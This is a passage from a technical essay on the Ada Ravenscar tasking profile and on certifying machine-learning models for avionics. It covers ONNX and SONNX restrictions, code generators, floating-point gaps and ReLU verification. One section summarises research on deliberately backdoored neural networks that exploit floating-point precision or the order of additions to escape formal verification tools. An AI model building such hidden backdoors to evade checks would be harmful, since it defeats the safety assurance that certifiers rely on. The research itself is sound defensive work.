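The 8th International Real-Time Ada Workshop met at the Ravenscar Hotel in North Yorkshire in April 1997, according to the newsgroup post *Space Station S/W in Ada* (Thornley, 1998). Two position papers led to a long discussion of tasking subsets. By the end, the participants had defined the profile in almost its present form.

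Later workshops made small changes. The 1999 meeting added suspension objects, which let one task wake another without passing data. In 2000 participants decided to submit the profile to the ISO group that maintains Ada. Burns reports in *The Ravenscar Profile* that at least two full implementations existed by then. The 2002 workshop confirmed the formal definition. The profile then became part of the Ada 2005 standard, and Ruiz notes in *Ada 2005 for High-Integrity Systems* that this obliged compiler vendors to implement it.

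ISO published a guide to the profile in 2005 and replaced it in January 2025 with *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile in high integrity systems* (ISO/IEC TS 24718:2025). The most important change was support for multicore processors.

### The rules and their reasons

A programmer adopts the whole profile with one line, `pragma Profile (Ravenscar);`. Most of its rules follow from the information that deadline analysis needs.

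The analysis starts from a complete list of tasks, so a Ravenscar program must declare all its tasks in advance and create them at start-up. Tasks can't create other tasks. They also can't end, because nothing could replace a task that ended, and its job would silently stop. Their priorities are fixed, except while they use shared data. The compiler may not insert hidden requests for dynamic memory, so engineers can determine before the tasks run how much memory they need.

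The processor always runs the ready task with the highest priority, interrupting a lower-priority task if necessary. Tasks of equal priority run in the order they became ready. An engineer can therefore tell which tasks could delay a given task.

A periodic task in Ravenscar looks much like this:

```ada
task body Read_Sensor is
   Next : Time := Clock;
begin
   loop
      delay until Next;
      Store_Reading;
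      Next := Next + Milliseconds (10);
   end loop;
end Read_Sensor;
```

`delay until` is an absolute delay, which ends at a stated time. Full Ada also has relative delays, which last for a stated duration, but these can make a task late. For example, a task might calculate at 7 ms that it should sleep for 3 ms to wake at 10 ms. If another task interrupts it for 2 ms before the delay begins, the first task sleeps from 9 ms to 12 ms. With `delay until`, it could have been set to wake at 10 ms despite the interruption.

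In full Ada, tasks can communicate directly through a rendezvous, in which one task calls another and whichever is ready first waits. A `select` statement lets a task wait for several possible callers, or stop waiting after a set time. An `abort` statement lets one task stop another. Ravenscar forbids all three. The length of a rendezvous wait depends on what the other task is doing, and `abort` makes a program's state harder to predict. According to AdaCore's *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021), support for `abort` also makes programs larger and slower even if they never use it.

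Ravenscar tasks interact mainly through protected objects. A protected object contains data and the operations that tasks may perform on it, and a task that changes the data has exclusive access while it does so. One of these operations can be an entry, which has a condition called a barrier. If a task calls the entry while the barrier is false, the task waits until the barrier becomes true. For example, a task that processes messages could wait at an entry with the barrier `Message_Ready` until another task stores a message and sets `Message_Ready` to true.

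Three rules make such waits predictable:

- Each protected object can have only one entry. With two, a single change to the data could open both barriers at once, and it would be unclear which waiting task should proceed first.
- Only one task can wait at an entry. If tasks could queue there, the length of the wait would depend on the length of the queue.
- The barrier must be a single Boolean variable, or simply a constant. The run-time system can then check it in a short, fixed time, and the check can't fail or change anything. If a programmer needs a compound condition such as "more than ten items and no fault", the program has to calculate it whenever the data change and store the result in the variable.

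These rules make some programs longer. In full Ada, a call that gives up after a time limit takes seven lines. Burns and colleagues provide a Ravenscar version, which needs an extra task and two protected objects. They offer several such workarounds for occasional use, but advise against using them to rebuild the full language.

### How ceiling locking works

Sharing data between tasks can cause priority inversion, in which an urgent task waits for a less urgent one with which it shares nothing. For example, a high-priority sensor task and a low-priority display task might share a protected object that contains the latest reading. If the sensor task needs the object while the display task is using it, the sensor task has to wait. Without further rules, a medium-priority control task could then interrupt the display task and keep the sensor task waiting for any length of time.

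Ravenscar prevents it with ceiling locking, which on a single processor works as follows:

1. The programmer gives each protected object a ceiling, which is a priority at least as high as that of any task that uses the object. In this example the ceiling is the sensor task's priority.
2. When the display task starts to use the object, its own priority immediately rises to the ceiling.
3. The sensor task becomes ready. Its priority is no higher than the display task's temporary priority, so it can't interrupt. Neither can the control task.
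4. The display task finishes with the object and returns to its normal priority. The sensor task runs at once and finds the object free.

While one task is using an object, no other task that uses it can run, so the run-time system doesn't need a separate lock. This works only if a task never pauses while using an object, since other tasks could run during the pause. Ravenscar therefore treats any such pause as an error.

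Ceiling locking also prevents deadlock, in which each of two tasks holds something the other needs. Suppose the display task starts using object X, the control task then starts using object Y, and each task needs the other's object. The control task could have run while the display task was using X only if its priority was above X's ceiling. But the control task also uses X, so its priority can't be above that ceiling, and the deadlock can't occur. The Ada Reference Manual's *Priority Ceiling Locking* gives this guarantee for single processors, except where an operation on an object calls another operation on the same object.

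Similar reasoning limits blocking, which is how long lower-priority tasks can delay a more urgent one. A lower-priority task can cause a delay only if it is already using an object whose ceiling is at least as high as the urgent task's priority. Only one task can be in that position, because its raised priority keeps the other lower-priority tasks from running. Once it finishes with the object, the urgent task runs before any of them. The worst blocking time is therefore the longest single use of any such object by a lower-priority task.

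Setting a ceiling too high makes some tasks wait longer than necessary. If a ceiling is too low, the program raises an error when a task whose priority is above it calls the object. A tool can find these mistakes in advance if the program text shows which objects each task calls.

### Calculating the worst response time

Engineers describe each task with four numbers:

- T is the task's period or, for a task that responds to events, the shortest time between two events.
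- D is its deadline, measured from the moment the task becomes ready.
- C is its worst-case execution time, the longest it could take if nothing interrupted it.
- B is its worst blocking time.

They then usually give the highest priority to the task with the shortest deadline. If each task's deadline is no longer than its period, no other way of assigning fixed priorities does better.

The worst-case response time R of task i is:

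Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Bᵢ + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

The sum covers every task j with a higher priority than task i. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up to a whole number", so ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ is the greatest number of times that task j can become ready while task i is waiting or running. Each time delays task i by up to Cⱼ.

R appears on both sides because a longer response leaves time for more interruptions. Engineers start with R = C, calculate the right-hand side, use the result as the new R, and repeat. If R stops changing, that value is the task's response time. If R exceeds the deadline, the task might be late.

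Suppose the three tasks have the following figures, each task's deadline equals its period, and the display task uses the shared object for at most 1 ms at a time.

| Task | Period and deadline (ms) | Execution time (ms) | Blocking (ms) | Worst response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Control | 20 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Display | 50 | 12 | 0 | 28 |

The sensor task has the highest priority, so its response time is 2 ms of execution plus 1 ms of blocking, or 3 ms. The control task needs 5 ms of execution plus 1 ms of blocking, and the sensor task can interrupt it once for 2 ms, so its response time is 8 ms. The control task never uses the shared object, but it still has a blocking time of 1 ms because the display task's raised priority delays it too.

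The display task takes three steps:

- In 12 ms, the sensor task can run twice and the control task once, so R = 12 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 21.
- In 21 ms, they can run three times and twice, so R = 12 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 28.
- In 28 ms, they can still run only three times and twice, so R remains 28.

All three tasks meet their deadlines.

A quicker test exists for tasks whose deadlines equal their periods. Each task uses a fraction C/T of the processor. If n tasks share no data, they all meet their deadlines as long as these fractions add up to no more than n(2^(1/n) − 1). This limit is 0.78 for three tasks and falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. Tasks that fail the test may still meet their deadlines. If the display task took 18 ms, the total would exceed the limit at 0.81, but the full equation gives the display task a response time of 36 ms, within its 50 ms deadline.

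Baker and Shaw's four jobs show the advantage of separate tasks over a cyclic executive. If tasks with shorter periods have higher priority, the equation gives D a response time of 18 units. If A then grows from 1 unit to 2, D finishes after exactly 20 units, just meeting its deadline. An engineer has to repeat the calculation, but doesn't have to split D into pieces or change its code.

These figures exclude the time that the run-time system uses. A real analysis adds the time spent switching between tasks, managing delays and handling interrupts, and the supplier has to provide figures for these or a way to measure them. Engineers can use estimated execution times to begin the analysis before the program is finished. Burns and Dobbing (2003), in *The Ravenscar Profile for Real-Time and High Integrity Systems*, count this as a major benefit, because timing problems are cheaper to fix early.

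### Certifying the tasks and the run-time system

A program that meets its deadlines can still calculate the wrong values. Tools such as those for SPARK were designed for sequential code, but they can also analyze Ravenscar tasks one at a time. The tool must treat shared data the way it already treats readings from an external device, as values that might change at any moment, so that two successive reads could differ. Engineers can then combine the results for each task to trace how information flows through the whole program.

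The run-time system needs certification too, because it is part of the finished program. This is very difficult for full Ada, whose run-time system has to handle aborted tasks, several queues at each object, calls that move from one queue to another, and tasks that must wait for the tasks they created to finish. These features interact, and the run-time system can be in a very large number of states. Ravenscar removes all these features, which leaves a run-time system small enough for developers to verify with the methods they use for ordinary sequential code. Burns and colleagues conclude that it can meet the strictest software standards.

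Compilers take advantage of this. GCC's *Pragma Profile* explains that choosing Ravenscar automatically selects a simpler and more efficient tasking library. *Mission-Critical On-Board Software Using the Ada 95 Ravenscar Profile* describes a Ravenscar run-time system for spacecraft whose developers aimed to test every statement, which is less than aviation's Level A requires. AdaCore describes the profile as widely used but gives no figures for faults or costs like those from SHOLIS, so it is hard to say how much Ravenscar has saved its users.

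### What the analysis leaves open

The calculation depends on correct execution times, which are hard to obtain. Loops with a fixed number of passes, like those in the code that evaluates most neural networks, help, but the hardware also affects execution time. Ruiz describes execution time on modern processors as highly unpredictable, because it depends on factors such as whether the data are already in the processor's fast cache memory. Engineers can measure many runs and still miss the slowest possible run.

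An error in one task's execution time can make a different task late. If the sensor task in the example took 5 ms instead of 2, it would still respond in 6 ms and the control task in 16 ms, both on time, but the display task could take more than 50 ms and miss its deadline. Designers sometimes give critical tasks a higher priority than their deadlines call for, to protect them from other tasks' overruns. A Ravenscar run-time system can measure a task's processor time, but it doesn't have to support handlers that run when a task exceeds its limit, which makes it harder for a program to recover.

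Tasks that respond to events need a limit on how often those events occur. If a faulty switch sends signals far more often than engineers assumed, the deadline analysis no longer holds. A programmer can prevent this by making the task sleep until a minimum time has passed before it accepts another event.

The analysis also can't show that the deadlines are right, as ISO/IEC's 2025 guidance points out. If an aircraft becomes unstable unless its controls respond within 5 ms, a proof that they always respond within 20 ms is of little use.

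Deadlines are also harder to check when a program runs on several processor cores. The argument for ceiling locking depends on a single processor running only one task at a time. If a task on one core is using an object, its raised priority doesn't stop a task on another core from trying to use the same object. The run-time system then needs real locks, and tasks may have to wait for work on other cores. Cores also compete for memory, so a task's execution time can depend on what the other cores are doing. Ravenscar now requires programmers to assign each task to a fixed core in advance. Even so, the Ada Reference Manual's *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles* warns that many of the guarantees for a single processor no longer apply.

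### Jorvik, a looser profile

Ada 2022 added a second profile, Jorvik, which AdaCore developed in 2016 for real-time and embedded software that doesn't need the strictest certification.

| Feature | Ravenscar | Jorvik |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in a protected object | One at most | Any number |
| Tasks waiting at an entry | One at most | Any number, though a programmer can set a limit |
| Barriers | One Boolean variable or a constant | Simple expressions such as `Count > 0` |
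| Relative delays | No | Yes |
| Calendar clock | No | Yes |
| Hidden memory allocation by the compiler | No | Yes |

A common example is a buffer into which some tasks put items while others take them out. A task must wait to put an item into a full buffer or take one from an empty one. In Jorvik the buffer is a single protected object with two entries. The Ravenscar version that Burns and colleagues provide needs a protected object, two suspension objects and extra code to coordinate them. It is written for one task putting items in and one taking them out.

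Jorvik's barriers still can't have side effects, raise exceptions or use recursion. The Ada standard doesn't specify how often the run-time system evaluates a barrier, but under these restrictions the frequency makes no difference. Engineers can still check deadlines, helped by a limit on the length of each queue.

AdaCore still recommends Ravenscar over Jorvik when a program needs certification or formal safety analysis, because a simpler run-time system costs less to certify. It also warns that workarounds for missing features move complexity from the run-time system into the application, where someone still has to analyze it. If a program needs many workarounds, a larger subset such as Jorvik may be the better choice.

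### What SPARK and Ravenscar had in common

SPARK and Ravenscar restrict different parts of Ada, but they succeeded under the same five conditions, which machine learning may or may not meet:

1. **The features that the designers removed were what made analysis difficult.** Pointers caused most of the aliasing that SPARK's tools would have had to track, and rendezvous and queues caused waits that nobody could bound.
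2. **Programmers could still write useful software.** SPARK was expressive enough for a system as large as iFACTS. Much control software already consists of periodic jobs and responses to events, which Ravenscar supports directly.
3. **People could define the property in advance.** The Ada standard defines run-time errors for every program. Deadlines differ from one system to another, but each is a single number that engineers can compare with a response time. Neither kind of check requires a full description of what the program is for.
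4. **A tool could check that a program followed the rules.** GNATprove does this for SPARK, and compilers enforce most of Ravenscar. In general, a program can break the rule about one waiting task without any sign of it until it runs. Developers can close this gap by letting only one task call each entry, which a tool can check in the program text.
5. **Engineers could do the analysis in parts.** In SPARK, a contract stands in for the code of a subprogram when a tool checks its callers. In Ravenscar, a few numbers stand in for each task when engineers calculate the response times of the others. If a task's code changes but its numbers don't, the earlier response times remain valid.

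## View one: restrict the model format and the deployed code

The code that evaluates a trained network is simpler than most software written in SPARK. It usually performs a fixed sequence of calculations on arrays, with no recursion, no linked structures and few branches. Engineers who take the first view restrict both the model's file format and the code that runs the model, much as SPARK and Ravenscar restrict Ada. They want to certify that the deployed code computes the function that training produced.

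### Why inference code suits a subset

A layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs has 5,000 weights and 50 biases, one added to each output. At 4 bytes each, these numbers occupy 20,200 bytes. Each output takes 100 multiplications and 100 additions, so the layer performs 5,000 of each whatever the input. An engineer can work out the loop limits and memory needs from the layer's dimensions alone.

This regularity also makes run-time errors easy to rule out. In SPARK, the weighted sum for one output could look like this, with weights and inputs limited to the range of an 8-bit integer:

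```ada
subtype Small is Integer range -128 .. 127;
type Vector is array (1 .. 100) of Small;

function Weighted_Sum (W, X : Vector) return Integer is
   Sum : Integer := 0;
begin
   for K in Vector'Range loop
      Sum := Sum + W (K) * X (K);
      pragma Loop_Invariant (abs Sum <= K * 16_384);
   end loop;
   return Sum;
end Weighted_Sum;
```

No product can exceed 128 × 128 = 16,384 in magnitude, so after K passes the magnitude of the sum is at most K × 16,384. After 100 passes the limit is 1,638,400, far below the largest 32-bit integer, so the sum can't overflow for any weights or input.

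Most tools of this kind generate C. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a compiler that turns networks trained in the Keras library into C restricted to simple constructs, so that existing tools can calculate execution times. *New Open-Source Release* (2026), from the German tool vendor emmtrix, announces a newer generator that produces C with a fixed memory layout and no memory allocation at run time.

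For some models, the amount of work depends on their own output. A language model, for example, runs repeatedly until it produces an end marker. A subset would have to exclude such models or limit the number of repetitions.

### A helicopter weight estimator

The most complete example from aviation is a model that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, which no on-board sensor can measure. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA implemented the model for two avionics processors. They assumed it would need Level C. The model's input is 25 readings, taken half a second apart, of 14 quantities such as speed, altitude and engine power.

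The team changed the network to make it easier to analyze. The original was a long short-term memory network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries information forward from each step. Its standard form uses exponentials, which are slow to compute, and the function max(0, x), which has no upper limit. The team replaced both with a "clamp", which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. Engineers could then calculate a range for every intermediate value and check that it fitted the chosen number type. Because the change alters the function the network computes, the model may need more training to recover its accuracy.

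The team also separated the weights from the code. DO-178C allows this through "parameter data items", data that affect a program's behavior but that developers manage separately from the executable. The code must then be safe for any weights within stated limits. If every input to a weighted sum is between 0 and 1, the result can't be larger than the sum of the weights' absolute values. The team therefore limited this sum, basing the limit on the untrained network's starting weights, and a tool checks each new set of weights against it. Engineers can retrain the model without changing or reverifying the code, just as a SPARK contract lets them verify one subprogram without looking inside another.

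The model had to run in under 1 millisecond. All its loops have fixed limits, and the two branches of each clamp take about the same time, so the software itself causes almost no variation in execution time. Valot and colleagues report no difficulty with speed. However, they measured execution times and left calculating the worst case, with margins for caches and competing processor cores, to a full certification project.

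### What the ONNX format leaves open

Developers usually train and deploy a model with different software, so they need a file format to move it from one to the other. Many use Open Neural Network Exchange, or ONNX. According to its documentation, ONNX defines a type of computation graph, a set of data types and a set of built-in operators. Each node of the graph is an operator, such as addition or convolution, and the connections carry tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators.

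In a certification project, this file would serve as a detailed requirement. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that ED-324, aviation guidance still in preparation, calls for an unambiguous description of the model between training and implementation. If the description were ambiguous, two teams could write code that gives different answers, and each could argue that its code was correct.

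ONNX wasn't designed for this purpose. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical account of what each model computes, and that it keeps changing. They had to define their language for stating properties of networks separately from any one version of ONNX. They also urge people who verify a model to record which version of ONNX they used, since some fail to do so.

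Flexible operators are another source of mistakes. If a programmer adds a list of three numbers to a column of three numbers, ONNX repeats both to fill 3 × 3 tables and adds the tables instead of rejecting the mismatch, so the result has nine numbers where the programmer may have expected three. In the Reshape operator, which rearranges a tensor, a dimension of −1 means "work this out from the rest" and a dimension of 0 means "copy this from the input", unless a separate setting makes 0 mean zero. *TorchLean* (2026) lists wrong shapes, unintended repetition of values, padding conventions and conversions between number types among the ordinary causes of machine-learning bugs.

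A restricted format also needs a tool that checks whether models obey its rules, as GNATprove does for SPARK. According to ONNX's security documentation, a model can pass the official checker and still contain operators that break the specification. Loading a model doesn't run the checker unless the developer requests it.

### SONNX, a profile for safety

A working group within the ONNX community is writing a restricted version of ONNX called SONNX, or Safe ONNX. The French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry leads the group jointly with Airbus, according to the institute's *Proposition stage IRT* (2025). *Dependable AI*, by group member Critical Software, also lists Thales, ONERA, the French atomic energy commission CEA and the University of Minho as members. SONNX is meant to meet industrial safety requirements without diverging from ONNX, according to DATE's *SONNX*, which summarises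 a 2026 conference talk by Eric Jenn of IRT Saint Exupéry. Existing tools should therefore still be able to read a SONNX model.

SONNX restricts ONNX one operator at a time. Each operator has a document that defines it in words, mathematical notation and examples. The document also lists the operator's inputs and attributes (settings such as the padding around an image) and gives the limits that ONNX and SONNX place on them. For addition, a profile could require both inputs to have the same shape, which would rule out the accidental 3 × 3 table. It would also need to account for number types, because an integer sum that is too large overflows, while a floating-point sum may become "infinity".

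The group then uses these documents to write formal specifications for individual operators and for whole graphs. Critical Software describes a graph specification with two levels. The abstract level permits more than one order of execution. The concrete level is an implementation that the group proved to be deterministic and to agree with the abstract level.

SONNX isn't finished. The group formed in 2024 and had not announced a release date in 2026, according to Roy and colleagues. Two papers from the group were due at conferences that year. At least one toolchain, Eclipse Aidge, has begun to adopt the profile, according to the DATE paper *Performance first, trust later*.

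### One operator from definition to C

*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, one of these two papers, has a public repository that shows how the group gets from a definition to code. Addition is the simplest example:

1. **Definition.** For two tensors A and B of the same shape, the result C has that shape too, and C[i] = A[i] + B[i] at every index i. If A is (1, 2) and B is (10, 20), C is (11, 22).
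2. **Abstract specification.** An engineer writes this definition in Why3, which GNATprove also uses. A tensor at this level is a mathematical object, with nothing about memory.
3. **Concrete implementation.** The engineer writes a second version in Why3 as a program that works on C-style data. Computer memory is a single long row, so the program stores a table one row after another. In a table with n columns, the element in row r and column c is at position r × n + c, counting from zero.
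4. **Proof of refinement.** SMT solvers try to prove the verification conditions, which together state that for all permitted inputs, the program stays inside its arrays and its result represents the tensor that the abstract specification defines.
5. **Extraction.** Why3 translates the concrete program into C.

At the heart of the C code is a loop along these lines:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
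```

This loop is simple enough to trust without a proof. Proof is more useful for convolution, where the code has several nested loops and each index calculation combines padding, step size and position.

The proof covers the Why3 program, so engineers still have to trust the translation into C and the C compiler. Some of the proofs need manual steps, and according to the repository, they may fail to run with other versions of Why3 or the solvers. SPARK users have the same problems with their most ambitious proofs. The repository's only complete network is a logistic regression, one of the simplest machine learning models.

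A student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, came closer to a realistic network. The students wrote contracts for nine ONNX operators and used Frama-C, a C verification tool, to check the sequence of calls that makes up LeNet-5, a small network from 1998 that recognises handwritten digits. Frama-C proved all 325 conditions, in under a second each on average. Together, the conditions show that no call goes outside its arrays, that the 27 intermediate arrays never overlap, and that tensor shapes match from layer to layer. But the proof relied on the operators' contracts and did not include their code, and the students left the arithmetic of convolution and the effects of rounding to future work.

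The weight estimator's developers chose not to use SONNX. Valot and colleagues object that few people in machine learning have adopted its format, and that fixing each operator's algorithm prevents programmers from optimizing code for particular hardware. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because Valot also co-wrote a paper on SONNX. Adoption may improve if SONNX stays compatible with ONNX, but the limit on optimization follows from the restriction itself. Critical Software suggests, as a compromise, that engineers use the slow, verified code as a reference and test faster code against it. This gives them reliable answers to compare against, but only for the inputs they test.

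### Predictable code and its speed

De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) designed ACETONE, the best-documented code generator for this purpose, to produce traceable C with a calculable worst-case execution time. It reads a description of a trained network, orders the layers so that each comes after those it depends on, and fills in a C template for each one, so a reviewer can match each piece of code to a layer of the model. Every layer writes its results to an array whose size is fixed in advance.

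*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) added support for several processor cores. ACETONE now assigns each layer to a core and sets the order in advance, so each core follows a fixed list, as in a cyclic executive. When one core needs another's results, it waits for a flag in shared memory that shows they are ready. Four cores need at most 24 extra variables for this.

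They tried it on a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with some layers that can run in parallel. They used a tool called OTAWA to calculate upper bounds on the execution time, and also measured ten runs on a real four-core processor.

| | One core (billion cycles) | Four cores (billion cycles) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound, whole network | 29.0 | 26.8 | 8% |
| Calculated bound, layers that can run in parallel | 4.81 | 2.60 | 46% |
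| Measured, whole network | 2.42 | 2.22 | 8% |
| Measured, layers that can run in parallel | 0.272 | 0.186 | 31% |

Four cores helped little because two early convolution layers took almost 90% of the time, and ACETONE didn't divide the work within a layer. At 1 GHz, the measured single-core run would take about 2.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for most control tasks.

OTAWA didn't support the processor that ran the tests, so the team calculated the bounds for a different, simpler chip. The calculated and measured times therefore can't be compared directly, and nobody has a proved bound for the hardware that ran the network. The measurements show why a bound matters. One layer took about twice as long in one of the ten runs as in the other nine, and loading the input took more than three times as long on four cores, because the cores competed for memory. The response-time analysis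 that Ravenscar makes possible requires a reliable worst-case time.

Most large networks run on graphics processors, which perform thousands of calculations at once. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues write that aviation is still moving from single-core to multicore processors and isn't ready for dedicated accelerators. Part of the difficulty is that the techniques for compiling fast code, according to DATE's *From models to Implementations*, differ significantly from those for bounding its execution time or proving that it conforms to the model.

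A more precise model description can solve part of the problem. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, de Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2024) extends another model format, NNEF, so that engineers can trace how they have divided a model's work among parallel units. It also describes an implementation on the graphics processor of an NVIDIA Xavier, an embedded computer. An engineer can then relate the parallel code to the model, but still needs a separate argument about how long the code can take to run.

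### The arithmetic gap

Mathematicians define a network over the real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ calculated from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The reordered expression 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit floating point, both orders give 1.

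A property proved for the real-valued network can therefore be false for the code that runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, demonstrated this by sabotaging a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above, and connected it so that an unexpected result made the network give wrong answers. One version recognised 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, which detected the order of additions, scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time.

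They then tested eight verification tools in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. The tools had correctly analyzed the real-valued network, which was not the one that ran. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) identifies the same gap in safety proofs for neural networks that control physical systems.

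These networks were built to deceive, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary networks often fail this way. Rounding usually changes an output very slightly. But a small difference can change the answer when two classes have almost equal scores, and a proof tool is supposed to cover such unusual cases too.

A restricted format could narrow the gap by specifying more of the calculation. In their 2025 paper, Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in a model's description:

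- The first is pure mathematics, with real numbers and no rounding.
- The second adds the number types, such as 32-bit floating point, and the result of any overflow.
- The third fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, and the method for approximating functions such as exponentials.
- The fourth also fixes how the processor carries out each step, including where it rounds.

Szász and colleagues conclude that a common family of proof methods, which calculate upper and lower bounds for each layer in turn, would be sound for the deployed network if they matched its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. A tool can do this only if the order is known and never changes. A model format can fix the order, and a simple processor running generated C can follow it, but a graphics processor may not follow it if its software rearranges sums to save time.

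Even then, the compiler can change the output. The weight estimator's developers required its output to match the trained model's bit for bit. They tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number type on their test data, and Valot and colleagues report that eight matched. In the ninth, the compiler had used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and so rounds once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting fixed this. All four integer versions matched, which is unsurprising because the order of integer additions doesn't affect the result as long as nothing overflows.

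The deployed model doesn't always have to match the trained one exactly. Suppose a requirement allows errors of up to 3 units and the trained model is never wrong by more than 2 units on the test data. The deployed model can then differ from the trained one by up to 1 unit and still meet the requirement on that data. The 2025 paper derives similar allowances for other measures, such as average error. These allowances give programmers some freedom to optimize, but a check on test data can't show how much the two models might differ on other inputs.

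### A faithful copy of the trained function

If all this works, an authority has good evidence that the deployed code computes the trained function, without run-time errors and within known limits on time and memory. This is as much as the usual SPARK proof provides for conventional software, and it would remove a real class of faults. In principle, the approach does not depend on the size of the model, because a larger network mostly repeats the same few operators.

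Restricting the model format and the deployed code leaves open whether the trained function is right. For the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues explain that no known formula gives the correct weight for a set of readings, so their performance requirements are statistical. The average error had to be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. On 2,110 test samples it was 1.9%, though a few of the individual errors could have been much larger.

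## View two: restrict the model so that its behaviour can be proved

Proving that deployed code computes the trained function is of limited use if the function is wrong. Engineers who take the second view want to prove how the function itself behaves, and would limit developers to kinds of model for which such proofs are practical.

Supporters of this view reason as SPARK's designers did, who removed troublesome features from Ada instead of waiting for a tool that could handle the whole language. Machine-learning developers can choose from many kinds of model, and they usually choose for accuracy and speed. If they also considered ease of proof, they might choose a network made only of linear pieces, a network whose output can't fall when a certain input rises, or a decision tree with a few hundred leaves. Many control functions have only a handful of inputs, all sensor readings with known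 ranges, so a small, simple model may be enough.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, proposes allowing such networks up to Level A. A network would qualify only if it had few inputs, all of them numerical and each with a fixed minimum and maximum. Developers would also have to use formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense test data to justify the claim that the network does nothing unintended. Networks that process images would not qualify yet.

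Traceability and structural coverage, the usual safeguards against unintended behaviour, don't work for a network's weights. A proof that a property holds for every permitted input could partly replace them, because it also covers the permitted inputs that testing missed.

### How a tool checks a ReLU network

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron calculates a weighted sum and then applies max(0, x) to it. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyze. Analysis is difficult because the pattern changes from one input to another.

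A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the main techniques. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a requirement states that y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest approach is interval bound propagation, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes as a set of rules for calculating bounds for each type of layer. Here it takes three steps:

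1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After max(0, x), each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is sound, since y never exceeds it, but it is too high to prove the requirement. If the tool reported a possible violation, that would be a false alarm. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent, although they can't both be active, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have opposite signs.

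Case splitting restores the missing information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the requirement holds.

Branch-and-bound combines these steps. The tool calculates a bound for the whole input region. If that bound proves the requirement, the tool stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem into two cases, calculates a bound for each, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose. It finishes when it has proved every case or found an input that violates the requirement. If the requirement had been that y never exceeds 0.8, splitting would have left a bound of 1 in both cases. A trial run with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would then have given y = 1, a counterexample.

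Only some neurons need a split. As *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, if the bounds show that a neuron's sum is always positive or never positive, the tool can treat that neuron as linear. The rest are "unstable", and k unstable neurons could require up to 2ᵏ cases. But one split often settles several neurons, as it did in the example.

Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual method, linear relaxation, which encloses each unstable neuron between straight lines. For a sum z between −1 and 1, the upper line runs from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, so max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. In the example, z is x₁ − x₂ for the first neuron and the negative of that for the second. Adding the two upper lines gives

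(z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The z terms cancel, so the tool gets the exact maximum without splitting. This rarely happens in larger networks. The gap between the lines and the true function causes an error at each unstable neuron, and much current research concerns which neuron to split next to remove the most error.

These tools check a property that somebody supplies. NASA's Prophecy instead infers likely contracts from a trained network, and a solver then tries to prove them. Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, describes each contract as a precondition that defines a "safe region" of inputs and a postcondition on the output. In the example, one such contract would be that if x₁ exceeds x₂ by no more than 0.5, then y is at most 0.5. This looks like a SPARK contract, but a SPARK developer normally writes down what the code is supposed to do. An inferred contract describes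 what the network already does, so an engineer still has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable.

### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

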